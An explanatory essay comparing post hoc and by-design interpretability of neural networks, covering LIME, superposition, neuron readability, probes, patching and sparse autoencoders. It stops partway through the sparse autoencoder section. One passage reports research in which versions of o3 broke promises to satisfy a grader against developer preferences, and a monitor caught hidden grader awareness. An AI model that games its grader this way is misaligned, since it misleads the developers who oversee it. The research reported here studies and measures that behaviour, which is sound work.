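# Explaining AI models after training or building them to be explainable and deterministic: trade-offs and evidence

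## What the two approaches are

Interpretability is the study of how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs, and researchers approach it in two ways. Post hoc interpretability means explaining a model after training, when the training wasn't changed to make the model easier to explain. Interpretability by design means building or training a model under constraints meant to make specified parts of its computation understandable. Most large AI models, including the language models behind chatbots, are trained only for performance, so most attempts to explain them are post hoc. Determinism, in its most common sense, means that a system gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. A model can be deterministic without being understandable, and the reverse is also true.

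### How a neural network works

A neural network is a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The intermediate results are called activations.

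A training program sets the network's weights, which start at random values. It runs examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs were. In gradient descent, the program works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with more examples, often many thousands of times.

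Most language models are transformers, a type of network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each position in the text, and its layers update that list with information from other positions. To predict the next token, the model computes a logit for each candidate token y, ℓ_y = h · W_y, where h is the final hidden state and W_y is the set of weights for y. A standard formula turns the logits of all candidates into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Developers often add reinforcement learning afterwards. The model writes whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

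All of this training grades the network's outputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Guide Labs, argues that this is why post hoc explanation is difficult. The training objective doesn't require internal representations to split into meaningful units, so someone explaining the model afterwards can't assume that they do. The paper is right that training doesn't guarantee such units, but it would be too pessimistic to predict that none will be found, because researchers have used post hoc tools to find recognisable structure in language models, including a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

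### One loan decision, explained in two ways

An imaginary lender uses a points score to decide on loans. An applicant gets 3 points for two years without a missed payment and 2 points for five years in the same job, and loses 1 point for every $10,000 of debt. The lender approves anyone with 3 points or more. An applicant with a clean payment record, two years in the job and $20,000 of debt scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the lender refuses. The score is itself the explanation for the refusal, so the applicant can check the arithmetic and see that either clearing the debt or staying in the job three more years would bring the total to 3.

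Machine learning can produce such a score. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines an interpretable model as one that meets constraints suited to its domain, so that people can more easily understand the model, its predictions or the data. The paper writes the training problem as minimising the average loss plus a constant C times an interpretability penalty, with hard constraints where needed. For a points score, the penalty might be the number of terms. A larger C then gives a shorter score, which may be less accurate.

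Now suppose that the lender uses a neural network with hundreds of inputs, and it gives the same applicant a 38% chance of repaying, below the lender's 50% cut-off. A loan officer could not learn why by reading the network's weights, but could use LIME. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced this method for explaining single predictions of any classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, runs each one through the network, and fits a short linear formula to the outputs. In the formula, the chance of repayment might fall by 6 percentage points for each extra $10,000 of debt.

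This looks much like the points score, but it describes a formula fitted to the network's behaviour near one application. Under the formula, clearing the debt would raise the applicant to exactly 50%, but the network may behave differently. For instance, it may rate people with no debt lower because they have little credit history. The formula also depends on which altered copies LIME happened to draw, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's output.

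Other post hoc tools read the network's activations, or change them to see what happens to the output. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes the two approaches by whether the interpretable parts are on the path of the computation, so that modifying them changes the output. The points in the score meet this test, but the terms of the LIME formula don't, because the officer could change them all and the network would still refuse the loan.

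### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

The best-known case against explaining black boxes is made by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). A black box here is a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. If an explanation agreed completely with what the black box computes, it would be the same model in readable form, and a lender would no longer need the black box. If the two disagree anywhere, the explanation is wrong there. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and Rudin concludes that if nobody can tell which ones, nobody can trust the explanation or the model behind it.

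Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs can misstate how the model produced them. Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of these models use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race, but both factors correlate with race in the data. An explainer could therefore fit a rule based on race that reproduces most of the predictions. Researchers call the agreement between outputs fidelity. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, so the race rule has high fidelity but low faithfulness.

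The argument is strongest against explanations that are stand-in models. Some post hoc statements are narrower and can be exactly true. For example, a lender can verify the counterfactual explanation "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" by running the altered application through the network. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, point out that such statements accurately describe the model's behaviour but cover only one case. Rudin thinks they are generally insufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would alter the outcome may differ between people.

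*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) compares stand-in models to models in science. Newtonian physics is false at very high precision and very small scales, but engineers use it every day because they know where it fails. An approximation to a network can likewise be useful to someone who knows the range over which it is accurate. This challenges the weakest premise of Rudin's objection, that nobody can tell good explanations from bad ones. But the condition is demanding, because it requires testing approximations and charting their limits, work that the paper says the field mostly avoids. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) sets a similar condition for using post hoc methods in science, that explanations must be acknowledged as approximate and must stand up to empirical checks.

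There is some evidence that imperfect explanations help. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw which areas of the X-ray had influenced the system. With this information, they were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The article also lists studies with the opposite result, including one in which explanations made the human-AI team perform worse.

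Better decisions do not show that an explanation is faithful, though. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an imaginary text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because they could spot wrong answers by the highlighted punctuation, but they would learn nothing true about how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness because anyone who could recognise the true explanation would already understand the model. They also want researchers to measure faithfulness by degree. Any approximation loses information, so critics can always find an input on which it fails, and every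 method would fail a yes-or-no test.

Researchers usually measure it by intervention. The explainer predicts how the output will change if someone removes part of the input or edits an activation, and then someone makes that change. In the loan case, the LIME formula predicts 50% for the applicant with no debt. If the network returns 31%, the explanation has failed for that intervention, even if it was accurate for smaller changes.

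### What counts as "by design"

Rudin proposes replacing black-box models with interpretable ones rather than explaining them, which is realistic for a lender with a dozen meaningful columns of data. But nobody has built a points score that can write or translate text. Designing a language model to be interpretable means constraining a large network, and at that size it is much less clear what kind of interpretability the design would provide.

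The field has no agreed definition of interpretability. Rudin holds that there cannot be an all-purpose one, because the useful constraints differ from domain to domain. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) says that existing definitions give no guidance on how to design an interpretable model, and proposes another. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) lists the competing definitions in an appendix table. Sokol and Vogt show why transparency alone does not make a model interpretable. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, can be inspected at any size, but no one can understand a very large one until an algorithm extracts shorter rules from it, and that extraction is itself a post hoc step. Even a short linear formula is hard to understand if its inputs are numbers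 with no human meaning.

It is more useful to ask what a given design guarantees. With a fully readable model, such as the points score, a person can follow the whole calculation. Other designs guarantee answers only to particular questions. A lender could constrain its network so that extra debt never raises an applicant's score. That would rule out the surprise in the loan example, where clearing the debt made things worse, but the rest of the network would be as hard to understand as before. Guide Labs' language model Steerling-8B offers a more ambitious guarantee, though still a limited one. It splits the logit of an output token into contributions from named concepts and a remainder that no concept accounts for. Madsen and colleagues, who set out formal conditions for such a model, call this "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and do not claim that people can understand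 every part of the network.

A guarantee of either kind needs testing. Researchers once treated attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each position draws on the others, as inherently interpretable. Attention lies on the path of the computation, as Gao and colleagues require, but later work cast doubt on whether attention weights give faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs evidence, and that researchers should test such models the same way they test post hoc methods.

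### Four meanings of determinism

People who want AI systems to be predictable often ask for determinism, and they can mean at least four different things by it.

The most common meaning of "deterministic" is that the same input always gives the same output. Chatbots usually lack this property because the software picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software pick the most likely token every time, which should remove the variation. But the AI company Thinking Machines notes in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that commercial services still give varying answers at that setting because of rounding in computer arithmetic. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) borrows a finer distinction from high-performance computing, between identical final results (external determinism), which users mostly care about, and identical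 step-by-step execution (internal determinism).

Repeatable training is a stricter requirement, under which a second training run must produce exactly the same weights. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) lists what a developer would have to fix and disclose: the exact training data (an equivalent dataset is not enough), the code that prepares it, the training settings, the initial weights or the random seed that generates them, and the software and hardware.

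A researcher may instead hope for stable mechanisms, meaning that networks trained from different random seeds reach their answers in similar ways even though their weights differ. Training does not ensure this. Models with the same accuracy can differ internally, and Madsen and colleagues note that they can yield contradictory explanations for the same input. In *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022), Leventi-Peetz and Östreich of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security trained two image-recognition networks and compared them to study how randomness in training affects explanations.

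Lastly, some people call a system deterministic when its behaviour follows stated rules. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the word for systems that apply explicit, human-written rules to structured inputs, so an auditor with the rules and inputs can reconstruct any decision. The points score would be deterministic in this sense if the lender had written it by hand.

Rule-following directly helps people understand a model because the rules are themselves an explanation, at least while they are few enough to read. Repeatable output doesn't explain how the model reached its answer. A trained network with fixed weights and no random sampling is already mathematically deterministic, giving the same answer whenever it receives the same input, yet researchers still find such networks opaque.

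Repeatable training does not make a model easier to explain either. It produces a second copy of the same weights, which the developer could have made by copying the file. Hatherley and colleagues use the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity, where experts cannot say how the data led to these weights, and inference opacity, where they cannot say why this input led to this output. An exact rerun removes neither kind of opacity. Stable mechanisms would help researchers more, because an explanation worked out on one network would apply to the next. But somebody would still have to work it out, and a mechanism can recur in every training run without anyone being able to understand it.

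An understandable model doesn't have to be deterministic either. A lender could turn the points score into a probability of approval and then approve applicants at random with that probability. Everyone would understand the procedure without being able to predict the outcome. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents, measures correctness separately from determinism because a repeatable run can be wrong and a correct run can be impossible to reproduce. Repeatability does make experiments on a network easier to interpret. If the same input always produces the same activations and output, a researcher who changes one activation and sees a different output knows that the intervention caused the difference.

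## Why learned circuits are hard to read

Training grades only a network's outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs get the same loss, even if a person could follow only one of them. This makes it harder to find circuits, the subsets of a network's parts and connections that carry out particular behaviours, because the loss does not favour tidy circuits over messy ones.

Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, one showing whether a text is in French and the other whether it is a question. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees would make each number a mixture of the two facts. Adjusting the weights applied to them to undo the rotation would keep the model's outputs and loss the same, but a researcher would find it much harder to say what either number meant.

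The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block usually found in each transformer layer, allows less of this freedom. It turns the hidden state into thousands of activations, called neurons, applies a non-linear function to them and adds the result back to the hidden state. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, rotating the activations would usually change the output. This gives some reason to expect single neurons to mean something, but researchers have disagreed for years about how many do.

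### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. In superposition, a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by using directions that overlap.

Say that a hidden state has two numbers and has to carry three features: whether a text is French, whether it is a question and whether it is about cooking. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three directions of length 1 fit at 120 degrees to each other:

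d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network adds up the directions of the features that are present to get the hidden state. To read a feature back, it multiplies the hidden state by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds the products. For a French text that is neither a question nor about cooking, the hidden state is (1, 0). The reading for French is correctly 1, but the reading for "question" is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5 instead of 0. This error, called interference, equals the cosine of the 120-degree angle between the two features' directions. In general, each reading is the feature's true value minus half the sum of the other two features' values.

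A ReLU, the function that turns negative values into zero, removes the interference completely when only one feature is present:

| Features present | Readings | Readings after the ReLU | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| French, question | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| French, question, cooking | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

Whether packing is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, the average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The network could instead give French and "question" a dimension each and drop cooking, for an average error of p. When each feature appears in 5% of texts, the error is about 0.004 with packing and 0.05 with cooking dropped, roughly thirteen times as large. The two errors are equal when each feature appears in about 46% of texts,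 and packing is slightly worse at 50%. Without the ReLU, which is non-linear, the error from packing would be 1.5p + 1.5p², so packing would be worse however rare the features were.

Large networks have far more dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, two directions chosen at random typically interfere by only about 0.03, positive or negative, so a hidden state can hold many more than 1,000 features as long as few of them are present at once. Sharing dimensions this way makes the hidden state harder to read. In the example, the first number in the hidden state is 1 for a French text and −0.5 for a question, and the state is (0, 0) both when every feature is absent and when all three are present. Researchers studying real networks also start without a list of features or directions. They try to recover both with sparse autoencoders, a post hoc tool that rewrites activations as combinations of a few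 features from a large dictionary.

### Neurons with several meanings

Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to apparently unrelated things. A famous example in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In a 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic, a rater scored the interpretability of neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about the neuron. An OpenAI project the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

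Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recounts these results and argues that the field misread the classic evidence. Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Cammarata attributes the illegibility of InceptionV1's last layer to flaws in the network's architecture, and says weak tools made the problem look worse. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), even the cat-and-car neuron responded to a single feature, a V shape that cats and cars share.

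Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles". In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata also describes how one job can grow into several that look unrelated. A neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

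The estimate is preliminary, and Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. His objection is compatible with the 90% figure, because someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

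In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later tested the idea more directly on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, known as experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to judge whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a lenient comparison. In a harder test, replacing a switched-off neuron with activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The paper still describes some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

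The count also depends on whether researchers look at what makes a neuron fire or at what it adds to the hidden state. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examines what neurons add. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds the token "John". Across the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

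These results weaken the case that individual neurons are unreadable, but there is still superposition in the rest of the network. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons that all write to a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so their directions have to overlap, even if each neuron's meaning is clear.

### Shared work, backups and changing roles

Even when each neuron is readable, a circuit can have too many neurons to list. If the right token's logit needs to rise by 5, one neuron can add all 5 or fifty neurons can add 0.1 each, and the loss is the same. Gradient descent changes every weight that would lower the loss, not only the most useful one, so many parts of the model easily end up sharing a task. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could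 still read the computation, although no single neuron held the answer.

Redundancy can also make the results of ablation, the standard test of whether a part matters, misleading. In ablation, a researcher replaces a part's activation, often with zero, and checks whether the output changes. Suppose neuron A adds its activation, 5, to the correct token's logit. A later neuron B computes ReLU(5 − A) and adds the result to the same logit. While A is active, B is 0. If the researcher sets A to zero, B rises to 5 and the logit stays the same. Ablating B alone also changes nothing, since B was already 0. Testing one neuron at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, although A was supplying the full 5. The effect appears only when the researcher ablates both, which lowers the logit by 5.

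Training can produce such a backup if B lowers the loss on inputs where A is inactive. Finding backups by testing every combination of parts quickly becomes impractical, because a network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

A part's role can also change with the input. In many recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate for the other. The other number can be positive or negative, so the same neuron adds a direction to the hidden state in some contexts and subtracts it in others. Tigges and colleagues sort each neuron's firings into "modes" by which parts of the model drive the neuron and which use its output. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. But one neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes, so a researcher who tested it only on text about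 Colorado would give it a label that is occasionally wrong.

The choice of text can also make neurons look more selective than they are. The pseudonymous researchers inneratom-ai (2026) found in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that expert neurons look unusually selective on the tokens that the router sends them. But when they grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, in two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from grouping the tokens. They have not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

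### What scale adds

Larger networks can represent finer distinctions. When Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, the small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car and the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. By this measure, neurons in larger networks are more precise and may be easier to describe, but there are many more of them.

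inneratom-ai measured the effect in 23 open language models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They asked how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times.

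The count of 286,000 neurons covers everything the model does to predict a token, including handling grammar, so the circuit for a single behaviour may be smaller. inneratom-ai themselves credit the research lab Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits of neurons can be both sparse and faithful. Still, a complete account of even one prediction by a large model would be very long, and the neuron count grows with model size.

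Deeper models allow longer chains of interaction between layers. What an early layer adds to the hidden state can reach the output directly or pass through any combination of later layers first, which can transform it. Each additional layer doubles the number of possible routes, so ten later layers allow 1,024 routes and thirty allow more than a billion. Most probably contribute little to a given answer, but a researcher can't tell in advance which to ignore. Some behaviours may also depend on many small contributions, and any short list of parts would then leave out much of the effect.

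### What reinforcement learning does to mechanisms

In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, each update changes the weights in proportion to R × ∇ log p(answer), where R is the answer's score, called the reward, and ∇ log p(answer) is the direction that makes the answer more likely. Two internal strategies that produce the same answer receive the same reward. The update strengthens whichever strategy the network used, even a bad one that happened to give a good answer.

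One result suggests that RL changes mechanisms less than its effect on performance would imply. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026; first version 2025) compared "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, with the base models they were trained from. The team used small sparse autoencoders to sort the sentences of each thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, which can include checking a result or backtracking. For each category, they then trained a vector that produces the behaviour when added to the base model's activations.

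These pieces made a hybrid. The base model wrote the answer, with the thinking model running alongside. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, a program read the current category from the thinking model's activations and added the matching vector to the base model. Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gap between base and thinking model the hybrid closed on three sets of maths problems. The table averages the three sets:

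| How the thinking model was trained | Model sizes (billions of parameters) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 0.5, 1.5, 7, 32 | 95%, 81%, 62%, 68% |
| Imitating another model's written reasoning | 1.5, 8, 14, 32 | −2%, −3%, 19%, 20% |
| Imitation, then RL | 32 | 20% |

Recovery averages 76% for the RL-trained models and about 8.5% for the four trained purely by imitation. The paper's figure of 11% for imitation-trained models matches its results only if it includes the mixed model. In the best large-model result, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved 69.5% of a set of school maths problems, the hybrid 95.5% and the thinking model 97.2%. The RL hybrids needed steering on only about 5–12% of tokens. In control tests on two of them, choosing the category at random cut recovery from about 77% to 20–28%, and using random vectors made the hybrid worse than the base model.

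Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that the base model can already perform, while imitation changes the steps themselves. If so, a researcher could look for the backtracking circuit in the base model, then for what RL changed about its trigger. But the hybrid doesn't explain the trigger, because it takes the timing from the thinking model. It also didn't close between 40% and 51% of the gap on the two harder problem sets for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter RL models. Venhoff and colleagues add that weak vectors may partly explain the low scores for imitation.

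*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) also supports this view, finding that a rank-1 part of the weight change accounts for most of the improvement in reasoning. A rank-1 change to a weight matrix responds to one direction in the layer's input and adds to one direction in its output, so it is about the simplest change possible. Its effects may still be complicated, since existing circuits pass them on. Longer training may also do more than adjust triggers, because some RL-trained models reliably solve problems that their base models fail to solve however many attempts they get.

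*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines models that aim for a high score from the grader, the automated process that evaluates their answers. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves the same way as one that follows the developer's intentions, so both earn full reward and training doesn't favor either one.

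The team from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by giving the grader and the developer opposite preferences. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise. If a model follows the grader, its behaviour should change with what it believes the grader wants.

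The team applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single RL run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Sensitivity to the grader also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, but the trend varied between evaluations. The results come from only one run, and the team limits its claims to the kinds of task it tested.

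The result of a circuit search can therefore depend on the choice of inputs. If a researcher studies honest answers on ordinary training tasks, the parts that track the grader and the parts that track the developer may be active together and affect the output in the same way. To distinguish them, the researcher needs cases where their effects differ, as in the promise task. Looking inside the model can then show what its outputs don't. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model wrote nothing about grading.

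Training can also spread traits that nobody rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) models this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's frequency to its correlation with reproductive success, and substitutes reward for reproductive success. Suppose half of a model's answers are wordy, and wordy answers receive an average reward of 0.6 while the others receive 0.4. If each answer's share grows in proportion to its reward, the wordy share rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 60% in one round. This happens even if the grader ignores length and wordy answers merely happen to be better. In a constructed test, the paper varied a trait's initial frequency and its correlation with quality, and the equation closely matched the trait's rise. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread.

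Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The goal is to find the pressures behind unwanted traits so that developers can change the training instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

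This work is a reason not to assume that every circuit has a purpose. A researcher who finds parts that make answers wordy may look for how wordiness helps, when it only accompanied something else that did. If a trait has to be present before RL can amplify it, an earlier version of the model should also contain some of the machinery behind it. Comparing versions may then be easier than explaining the final one from scratch.

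### Structure that training produces anyway

Training with a loss that ignores legibility can still produce simple structure, because simple structure sometimes lowers the loss. A network that represents a property in one consistent way can reuse that representation in many places. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which addresses an old worry that each layer uses its own code. The vectors in the Venhoff study are also simple, since a single direction in a base model's activations can trigger a recognisable kind of reasoning step.

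Some structures appear at recognisable stages of training. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed a 3-million-parameter transformer through 50,000 training steps. The model had two layers, each with eight attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. For each token and each head, the team estimated how small changes to the head's weights affected the prediction of that token compared with predictions in general. This gave each token a profile of 16 numbers, and the team drew a map that placed tokens with similar profiles close together.

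At step 900 the map showed little organisation. Over the next 8,000 or so steps, tokens separated by type, such as the beginnings and ends of words. By step 17,500 the model had formed an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. After "the cat" has appeared once, the circuit helps predict "cat" the next time "the" comes up. Researchers already knew about this circuit, but the map also showed a group they had not noticed before, which the paper calls the "spacing fin" and links to counting spaces and line breaks.

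Three more models with different random seeds developed in much the same way. The loss did not specify any of these structures, so training can produce recurring order that people can recognise. But this transformer had no MLP neurons and only 16 heads to examine, and some of the order came from outside the network. For instance, the spacing fin is prominent partly because of how the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, handled spaces.

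## Post hoc tools and how well they recover a model's computation

Researchers can study a trained model by reading its activations with linear probes, changing them with activation patching, or training a second network to rewrite them in more readable terms. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs rely on this third approach. With each tool, researchers can answer a narrower question than how the model works as a whole.

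### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that tests whether activations contain a particular piece of information. To build one for French, a researcher runs texts through the model, some French and some not, and records the hidden state h at one layer. A training program then looks for weights w that make

p = sigmoid(h · w)

close to 1 for the French texts and close to 0 for the others. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model's own weights stay as they were. The researcher ends up with a direction in the activations, w, and a score for any new text.

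Probes take little compute to train and are often accurate. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained them on 500 concepts at each of four layers in Google's Gemma 2 models, with 144 examples per concept. To make the test harder, some texts used a related word in a different sense. The score was the chance that a probe rates a text with the concept above a text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes averaged 0.940, but a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, reached 0.914. Most of what the probes detected was available from the words alone, so a high score is weak evidence about what the model does with a concept.

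A probe can decode information that has no effect on the output. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state are both 1 for French text, and later layers use only the first. A probe that reads the second number would be right every time, but setting that number to 0 would leave the model's answer unchanged. Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads requires intervening, for example by changing the number and checking whether the output changes.

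Wu and colleagues added each probe's direction to the activations while the model answered unrelated instructions. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 on how fluent they were, how well they followed the instruction and how well they included the concept, and the team combined the three ratings into one score. Adding probe directions scored 0.098, compared with 0.894 for telling the model in the prompt to include the concept.

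However, poor steering doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, because the best direction for detecting a concept may be a bad one for changing it. For example, if one activation equals "French" plus "formal" and another equals "formal" alone, the best detector for French subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Adding that direction to the activations makes the text more French but also less formal. A cruder method uses the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it, which avoids some of this problem. In the same tests, it detected concepts as well as the probes did (0.942) and steered better (0.239), though still far worse than a prompt.

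### Activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes.

A researcher runs a model on the prompts "Paris is in the country of" and "Tokyo is in the country of". Let D be the logit for "France" minus the logit for "Japan", and suppose that D is 4 for the Paris prompt and −4 for the Tokyo prompt. The researcher then reruns the Paris prompt, replacing the layer 10 hidden state at "Paris" with the one recorded at "Tokyo". If D falls to −2, this patch has produced (4 − (−2)) / (4 − (−4)) = 75% of the full change, so most of the information that decides the country must pass through that position at that layer. Repeating this for every layer and position maps where the information travels.

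The map shows where the information is, but not how the model represents it. Copying the whole hidden state also copies everything else about Tokyo, such as the language people speak there. A test called RAVEL therefore checks whether, after an edit meant to change only the country, the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that people in Paris speak French.

Patching can also miss important parts of the computation, because it can't detect anything that works the same way in both runs. Comparing the Paris and Tokyo prompts, for example, can't show how the model determines that the answer should be a country. Backups can also hide parts, as they do in ablation, depending on the direction of the copying. If either of two neurons is enough to produce "France", copying one from the Paris run into the Tokyo run restores that answer, but copying one the other way changes nothing. A patched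 network may also behave atypically, because it combines some activations about Paris with others about Tokyo, and that state may never occur naturally.

Patching gives a percentage for one part of a model and one pair of prompts, and the researcher has to choose both. There is no general figure for the share of a model's behaviour that patching explains.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and patches need a researcher to name the concept or the contrast in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find the features itself, including those that superposition has packed into overlapping directions. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from z:

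z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The entries of z are called latents. Each latent has its own direction in W_dec, so the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus the constant b_dec. Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the latents' values and multiplies the sum by a constant λ, which pushes most latents to zero. Newer designs limit the number of active latents more directly. TopK SAEs, for instance, keep only the k largest and set the rest to zero.

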